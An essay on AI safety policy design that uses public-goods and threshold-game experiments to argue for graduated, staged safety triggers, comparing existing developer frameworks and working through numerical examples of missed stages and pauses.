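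*Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* describes a similar trade-off between the cost of acting immediately and the greater exposure to floods that comes with trying to learn first. It distinguishes three sources of learning: scientific progress, statistical evidence and flood disasters. Waiting is worthwhile only if useful information arrives in time, and the article cites research suggesting that some climate uncertainty could last for centuries.

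AI developers learn faster than that, since each new model gives them more evidence. But waiting will not tell them everything they need to know. To learn whether attackers can defeat a particular safeguard, for example, they have to build it and let people attack it. Learning from early incidents may be acceptable for banks facing fraud, because the first losses are small, but the first incident involving a weapon of mass destruction could be catastrophic.

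False alarms may also make later warnings less credible. If each early trigger has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a real danger, the chance that three independent triggers will all be false alarms is about 22 per cent. After three false alarms, employees and investors might ignore the fourth trigger, even though the developer had set all of them sensibly. Naam's criticism of AI forecasts shows how easily a warning that looks exaggerated can be used against the people who issued it.

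Developers can limit this damage by stating in advance what a trigger means. For example, they can say that a model may be 16 months from a dangerous capability rather than that it is dangerous, because only the first claim can remain credible if the danger is slow to appear. They can also publish how often earlier triggers proved right. Waiting for certainty also damages credibility, since outsiders have little reason to trust the next threshold if a developer repeatedly discovers that its models have already passed one.

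A harder objection is that an early trigger gives a company more time to change its mind. When a weak model sets off the trigger, the danger is distant but the company must pay for safeguards immediately, so managers may decide, sometimes correctly, that they set the trigger at the wrong point. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would make it harder to move the trigger merely because the work had become inconvenient, but that body would need enough access to the test results to tell whether a change was justified.

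## Splitting one trigger into stages

A graduated trigger spreads the work and expense of preparing early over several stages. Each stage requires some of the safeguards, and the later ones are due only if models keep improving. If the developer falls behind, this becomes clear before the model is dangerous. Economists have studied similar arrangements for decades, mostly in games where people pay for something in instalments.

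### Small steps and trust

The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two parties consider a deal in which each will send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to keep its money once the other has paid, and since both can foresee this, they may never reach agreement. Schelling suggests dividing the gift into a series of small ones, so that "each can try the other's good faith for a small price". *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) quotes the passage at length. With ten instalments of $100,000, neither party ever has to risk more than $100,000 on the other's honesty.

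A selfish party would not pay the last instalment, because nothing follows it. The other party, expecting this, has no reason to pay the instalment before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first payment. Small steps therefore work only if people are not entirely selfish, or if they have some special reason to make the last payment.

Georgiadis and Powell (2019), in lecture notes on projects of this kind, trace the formal theory to Admati and Perry. In their 1991 article, two partners take turns paying towards a project that is worth nothing until it is finished, and neither can get their money back. Each partner therefore considers only how much money is still needed. Someone who pays a lot early makes the project cheaper for the other partner but gains no leverage over them, so the partners may never start a project that would be worth more to them together than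 it costs.

### Why the last payment matters

Marx and Matthews (2000) are more optimistic in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*. Their players can contribute any amount in any period and see only the total so far. The players can nearly complete the project if there are enough periods, they have similar preferences, and either they are patient or the periods are short. Duffy and colleagues turned a simplified version into an experiment, and its numbers illustrate how the theory works.

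Three players have six chips each. Each chip a player keeps is worth 10 cents to that player. A chip in the group account pays 5 cents to each of the three players, so it is worth 15 cents to the group but only 5 to the player who contributed it. The project is complete when the account holds 12 chips, and each player then gets a 10-cent bonus, for a total of 70 cents from the account.

With a single round, nobody should pay. A player who completes the project by adding two chips gives up 20 cents and gets 20 back, and anyone who has to add more than two loses money. So three players would pay at most six chips, half of what they need.

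With four rounds, the players can succeed. Suppose each player pays one chip a round as long as the total shows that the others have done the same, and stops for good if it doesn't. The table shows what a player earns by being the first to stop.

| First round in which the player pays nothing | Chips in the account at the end | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70 cents |
| 2 | 5 | 75 cents |
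| 3 | 8 | 80 cents |
| 4 | 11 | 85 cents |
| Never | 12 | 90 cents |

A player always loses money by stopping, but the loss shrinks as the project nears completion. Without the bonus, the last row would be 80 cents, so a player would do better to stop in round four, and the arrangement would unravel from the end, as Schelling's instalments do.

A rule for AI developers could create a similar bonus. If a developer may release its model only when every safeguard is ready, finishing the last one brings a large reward. If it may release the model with most of them ready, it has much less reason to finish the rest.

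Even with the bonus, groups can fail in theory, because paying nothing remains an equilibrium and a single missed chip ends all further payment, whether the player missed it on purpose or by mistake. In the model in *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project*, people who each act for themselves give up some large projects that a cooperating group would find worth completing, and they take too long to complete the ones they do undertake.

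### Paying once or several times

Duffy and colleagues ran this game in Pittsburgh with one round or four, and with or without the 10-cent bonus. Players contributed significantly more over four rounds than in one, but neither theory explains why. Marx and Matthews would predict that the increase depends on the bonus, and it did not. The increase also appeared when players learned nothing about the others' payments between rounds, so they could not have been testing anyone's good faith.

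Perhaps people simply give more when asked four times. The evidence on the bonus also conflicts. *Dynamic contributions to a public project* (Baker, 2018) summarises a later study, combining theory and experiment, which found that a benefit on completion was crucial and did more than raising the value of each contribution along the way.

Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, proposed that small commitments help because they protect people from paying much more than the rest of their group. The best evidence for this comes from Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*. They put 368 people into groups of four for an ordinary public goods game with no target. In each of five rounds, every player received 100 units, and each unit paid in returned half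 a unit to each of the four members. Some groups made one decision a round, while others made five and could add to their payment each time. Half the groups of each kind also had a ratchet rule, under which nobody could pay less in one round than in the round before.

| Average payment per round | No ratchet | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| One decision a round | 31.5 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions a round | 59.5 | 58.4 |

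Smaller and more frequent payments nearly doubled what people gave. In the groups with one decision and no ratchet, players who had paid more than the others cut their next payment by 17.2 units on average, while those who had paid less raised theirs by only 6.2. Differences between players therefore lowered the total. With five small decisions, the differences stayed much smaller. But these players could all see how much the others were paying, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of being asked more often. Duffy and colleagues may have observed only the second.

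The ratchet had no overall benefit. Among groups with one decision a round, it lowered first-round payments from 46.4 to 20.9 units and raised last-round payments from 11.1 to 35.6. Gallier and Sturm (2021) had found the same pattern in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*. People start low because a generous first payment raises the minimum they must pay later, when others may be taking advantage of them.

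One popular idea for AI policies is that a company may tighten its commitments but never loosen them. This rule would stop the kind of late revision that Anthropic made in 2025, but it also gives every company a reason to promise little at first. A graduated trigger avoids this problem if all its stages are fixed in advance, because doing well at the first stage then doesn't increase the demands at the second.

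### Interim targets in the collective-risk dilemma

None of those games had a disaster to avoid. Milinski and colleagues later added an interim target to the collective-risk dilemma and ran the game with 57 groups of six. Players paid from an operating fund and stood to lose a separate endowment. Rich players had €40 to spend and €60 at stake, and poor players had half as much of each. The €120 target, the ten rounds and the 90 per cent risk were the same as in the standard game.

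In about half of the groups, players also had to collect €60 by the end of round five. If they missed this interim target, each of the remaining five rounds carried a 20 per cent chance of a "climate event" that destroyed a tenth of everyone's money. The table gives the results. Where the article reports only percentages, the counts were derived from those percentages and its statistical tests.

| Players | Interim target | Groups that had €60 after round five | Groups that reached €120 |
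|---|---|---|---|
| Six poor | No | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Six poor | Yes | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Three poor, three rich | No | 1 or 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Three poor, three rich | Yes | 10 or 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Six rich | No | — | 8 of 8 |
| Six rich | Yes | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The interim target clearly brought payments forward, even though the penalty for missing it was mild. A poor player who had paid nothing could expect to lose about €5 to climate events, and would have had to pay €10 to help avoid them. The interim target was worth meeting only because the same €10 also counted towards the €120 final target. In mixed groups, the rich players paid more when the poor players paid less, but only if there was an interim target.

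The evidence that more groups succeeded in the end is much weaker. Nineteen of the 29 groups with an interim target reached €120, compared with 15 of the 28 without one, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Payments peaked in round five and then fell. They recovered in the rich and mixed groups but stayed low in the poor ones. At least four groups met the interim target but missed the final one.

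This is hardly surprising for the poor groups. Each group's six members had €120 to spend in total, exactly the sum they needed, so the group would fail if even one player kept €2. An interim target can ensure that a group still has some slack halfway through only if the group had slack to begin with.

Among the mixed groups that failed, those with an interim target came closer to the threshold, paying about €113 on average compared with €97 for those without one. An interim target may therefore turn some wide failures into narrow ones, which cost the players more. The mixed groups without an interim target also complicate the case against late payment, because at least five of the seven that succeeded had been behind the even pace at half-time, perhaps by very little, and caught up without help.

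Freytag, Güth and colleagues (2014), in *Is regulation by milestones efficiency enhancing?*, tested a harsher version. In their game, a group that missed an interim target risked losing everything immediately, just as it did if it missed the final target. They varied the size of the interim targets, the return on contributions and the risk of loss. The interim targets had some effects but did not guarantee that groups reached their targets. Wicker similarly found that when early payments counted for more, players paid earlier but did not clearly succeed more often.

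A group can also use an interim target to see how it is doing, and that information might help even if there is no penalty for missing the target. Erkal, Koh and Lam (2022), in *Time-Based and Milestone-Based Feedback*, registered an experiment to compare milestones with real-time feedback. A result would be useful for AI policy because publishing a developer's progress is much easier than punishing the developer for falling behind.

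### Raising the stakes gradually

Interim targets divide one large sum. Another approach starts people on a small task and gives them larger ones as they succeed. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this with a weakest-link game, the rule that best fits security against theft. Groups of four played 12 periods, and in each period a player could pay a fixed stake or nothing. If all four paid, each got back double the stake. If anyone paid nothing, those who had paid lost their stakes.

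The stake was the same for everyone in the last six periods, 14 points in most sessions, but groups reached it in different ways.

| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups that succeeded in period 7 | Groups that succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 2 throughout | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Rising from 2 to 12 in equal steps | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Over the last six periods, the groups with rising stakes did significantly better than those that started at 14. Their advantage over the groups that jumped from 2 to 14 is less certain (*p* = 0.06).

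A player who cares only about average earnings should pay if there is at least an even chance that all three others will. This is true at any stake, because a larger stake raises the possible gain and loss equally. But people expect others to be more willing to risk 2 points than 14. In the first period, over 90 per cent of players paid the low stake and about 60 per cent paid the high one. Because all four had to pay, this difference meant that most groups succeeded at the low stake and most failed at the high one.

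After that, a group that had succeeded usually succeeded again at the same stake or a slightly higher one, and a group that had failed rarely recovered. The jump from 2 to 14 reduced the share of paying players by only about 15 percentage points, but it reduced the share of successful groups by almost 40.

The first stage therefore matters a great deal. If it is easy, nearly every developer will meet it, and each will have some reason to trust the others at the next stage. But an easy stage also gives little warning that a developer is falling behind.

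The trust that builds up may also not carry over to a new group. Ye and colleagues later moved the players into new groups. Those who had played with rising stakes were more likely to contribute at first (86 per cent against 74 per cent), but the difference disappeared after one period. A company that joins after the early stages might damage the trust among the others just as quickly.

Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen, who used subsidies to revive cooperation after it had failed. When the final subsidy was large, introducing it all at once worked better than raising it gradually. Small steps may work well for maintaining cooperation but poorly for restoring it.

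Two features of the game by Ye and colleagues make the gradual approach look better than it is. Players earned a reward as soon as they succeeded at each stage, whereas the first third of a set of safeguards may be of little use without the rest. Players also did not know that the stakes would rise, so they had no reason to hold back early to avoid larger demands later.

### What existing AI policies ask for at each stage

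Several AI policies already have levels or tiers, but they divide up different things.

| Design | What marks a stage | What the developer must then do | Who decides whether it has done so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety levels | A model reaches the capability threshold for the next level | Have the whole set of safeguards for that level in place | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Early warning tests suggest that a model may soon reach a critical level | Draw up a response plan | Google DeepMind |
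| Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice | A set amount of time or computing power, or a step in development | Run a lighter round of tests | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice | A measurable level of capability | Apply the safeguards it has said that tier would need | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |

Each of Anthropic's levels is a separate target with one trigger of its own, although together they look like a graduated trigger. The work for level 3 does not count as part of the work for level 4, and the scale does not require Anthropic to have half of the next level's safeguards ready when a model is halfway there. The step from one level to the next can also be very large, more like the jump from 2 points to 14 than a gradual rise.

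Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closer, because they call for action before a model is dangerous. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks but not the critical level. It responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. That is a sensible first stage, but a plan is much easier to produce than a working safeguard, and the policy sets no milestones for that work between the alert and the critical level.

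The European Code sets separate requirements for testing models and planning safeguards. Its trigger points make developers check their models regularly, which shortens the gap between tests. Its tiers, which must include at least one that the model has not yet reached, make developers say in advance what safeguards a more dangerous model would need. OpenAI had not published a description of safeguards for its Critical level when it needed one in August 2026. But under the Code, developers choose where the tiers lie and can place them so far apart that they work like a single trigger.

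Unlike the interim targets in the experiments, none of these designs requires a larger share of the work to be finished as capability rises.

### A trigger in three stages

Suppose a set of safeguards takes 12 months to build, in three blocks of four months each. The developer starts when its models reach one eighth of the dangerous level. The first block must be ready at one quarter, the second at one half, and the third at the dangerous level itself. If capability doubles every four months, as the developer expects, the developer finishes each block exactly on time.

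Now suppose that it doubles every three months instead.

| Capability reached | Expected | Actual | Work that should be finished | Work finished | Behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Month 4 | Month 3 | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| One half | Month 8 | Month 6 | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| The dangerous level | Month 12 | Month 9 | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months |

The developer misses the first stage at month three, with nine months of work left and six months to do it. With a single trigger and a single deadline, it would not break any promise until month nine, when the model would already be dangerous and the safeguards would still be three months away. A careful developer would notice from its tests that models were improving faster than expected even without stages, but missing a stage obliges it to act and lets other people see that it must.

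Dated goals, like those in Anthropic's roadmaps, would give no such warning here. The developer would finish its blocks on schedule in months four, eight and 12, even though the danger arrived three months too soon.

After missing the stage, the developer still has to make up the lost time. To finish on time without pausing, it would have to work one and a half times as fast for the next six months. If it can speed up by only 20 per cent, it completes 7.2 months' worth of work by month nine and needs another six weeks. The early warning then halves the final delay, but the developer still has to pause for those six weeks.

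If the developer tests only in months two and five, it may not learn until month five that it missed the first stage, which leaves four months instead of six.

### After a missed stage

The simplest rule would be to hold capability constant until the missing block is ready. In the example, the developer would pause for one month at one quarter of the dangerous level. It would then reach half the dangerous level in month seven and pause until month eight. It would reach the dangerous level in month 11 and pause until month 12. It would lose three months in total, the same as with one long pause at the end.

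Consistent with Schelling's reasoning, splitting the pause limits how much of its lead a company risks at once. A company that stops for one month risks a month's lead and can see whether its rivals keep to their own stages before it has to stop again, whereas a single three-month pause at the end risks three months' lead when the model is most valuable. Splitting also means that a company unwilling to pause would first refuse at one quarter of the dangerous level, when rivals and governments still have about six months to respond.

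The experiments give limited guidance on how heavy the penalty for a missed stage should be. The mild penalty in Milinski and colleagues' game was enough to bring payments forward, while the harsher one in Freytag and colleagues' game did not guarantee success. But the games also differed in other ways, so this does not show that mild penalties work better. Mild penalties do have a practical advantage, because a company is less likely to rewrite its policy to escape them.

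In Marx and Matthews' theory, everyone stops contributing as soon as somebody falls short. This punishment would be a bad model for AI developers, because one company's missed stage would lead the others to abandon their own safety work. The penalty for a missed stage should apply to the development of more capable models and leave the work on safeguards untouched.

The requirements at each stage also have to be roughly the right size. In a threshold game in *Facing Inflated Rules* (Grund and Monschau, 2025), people followed a rule less often when it required more than the group needed, although some still followed it and so contributed too much. A developer that thinks the first stage is excessive may doubt the later ones too, even if they are well judged. Publishing the reasons for each stage, including its safety margin, would at least let people argue about the numbers before a deadline.

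A developer can also meet a stage's requirements without showing that a safeguard works, by writing a plan, buying a security product that nobody has configured properly, or counting a filter as finished before anyone has tried to get past it. To guard against this, outside testers could attack the safeguard and report whether it held. For partly finished work, they could check a narrower claim, for example that a filter already stops one kind of request.

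The order of the work creates a subtler problem. Suppose the developer divides the same 12 months of work into two easy blocks of two months each, followed by a hard block of eight. With capability doubling every three months, the developer finishes the first block one month early and the second two months early. The model still becomes dangerous at month nine, when the safeguards are three months from completion, as before, but this time no stage has given any warning.

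A developer has an obvious reason to arrange things this way, and may do so unintentionally, since most people start with the tasks they understand. The remedy is to judge each stage by the work remaining as well as the work completed. At half the dangerous level, the developer in this example has six months of work left but only three months to do it. An outside reviewer who asked for both figures would see the shortfall.
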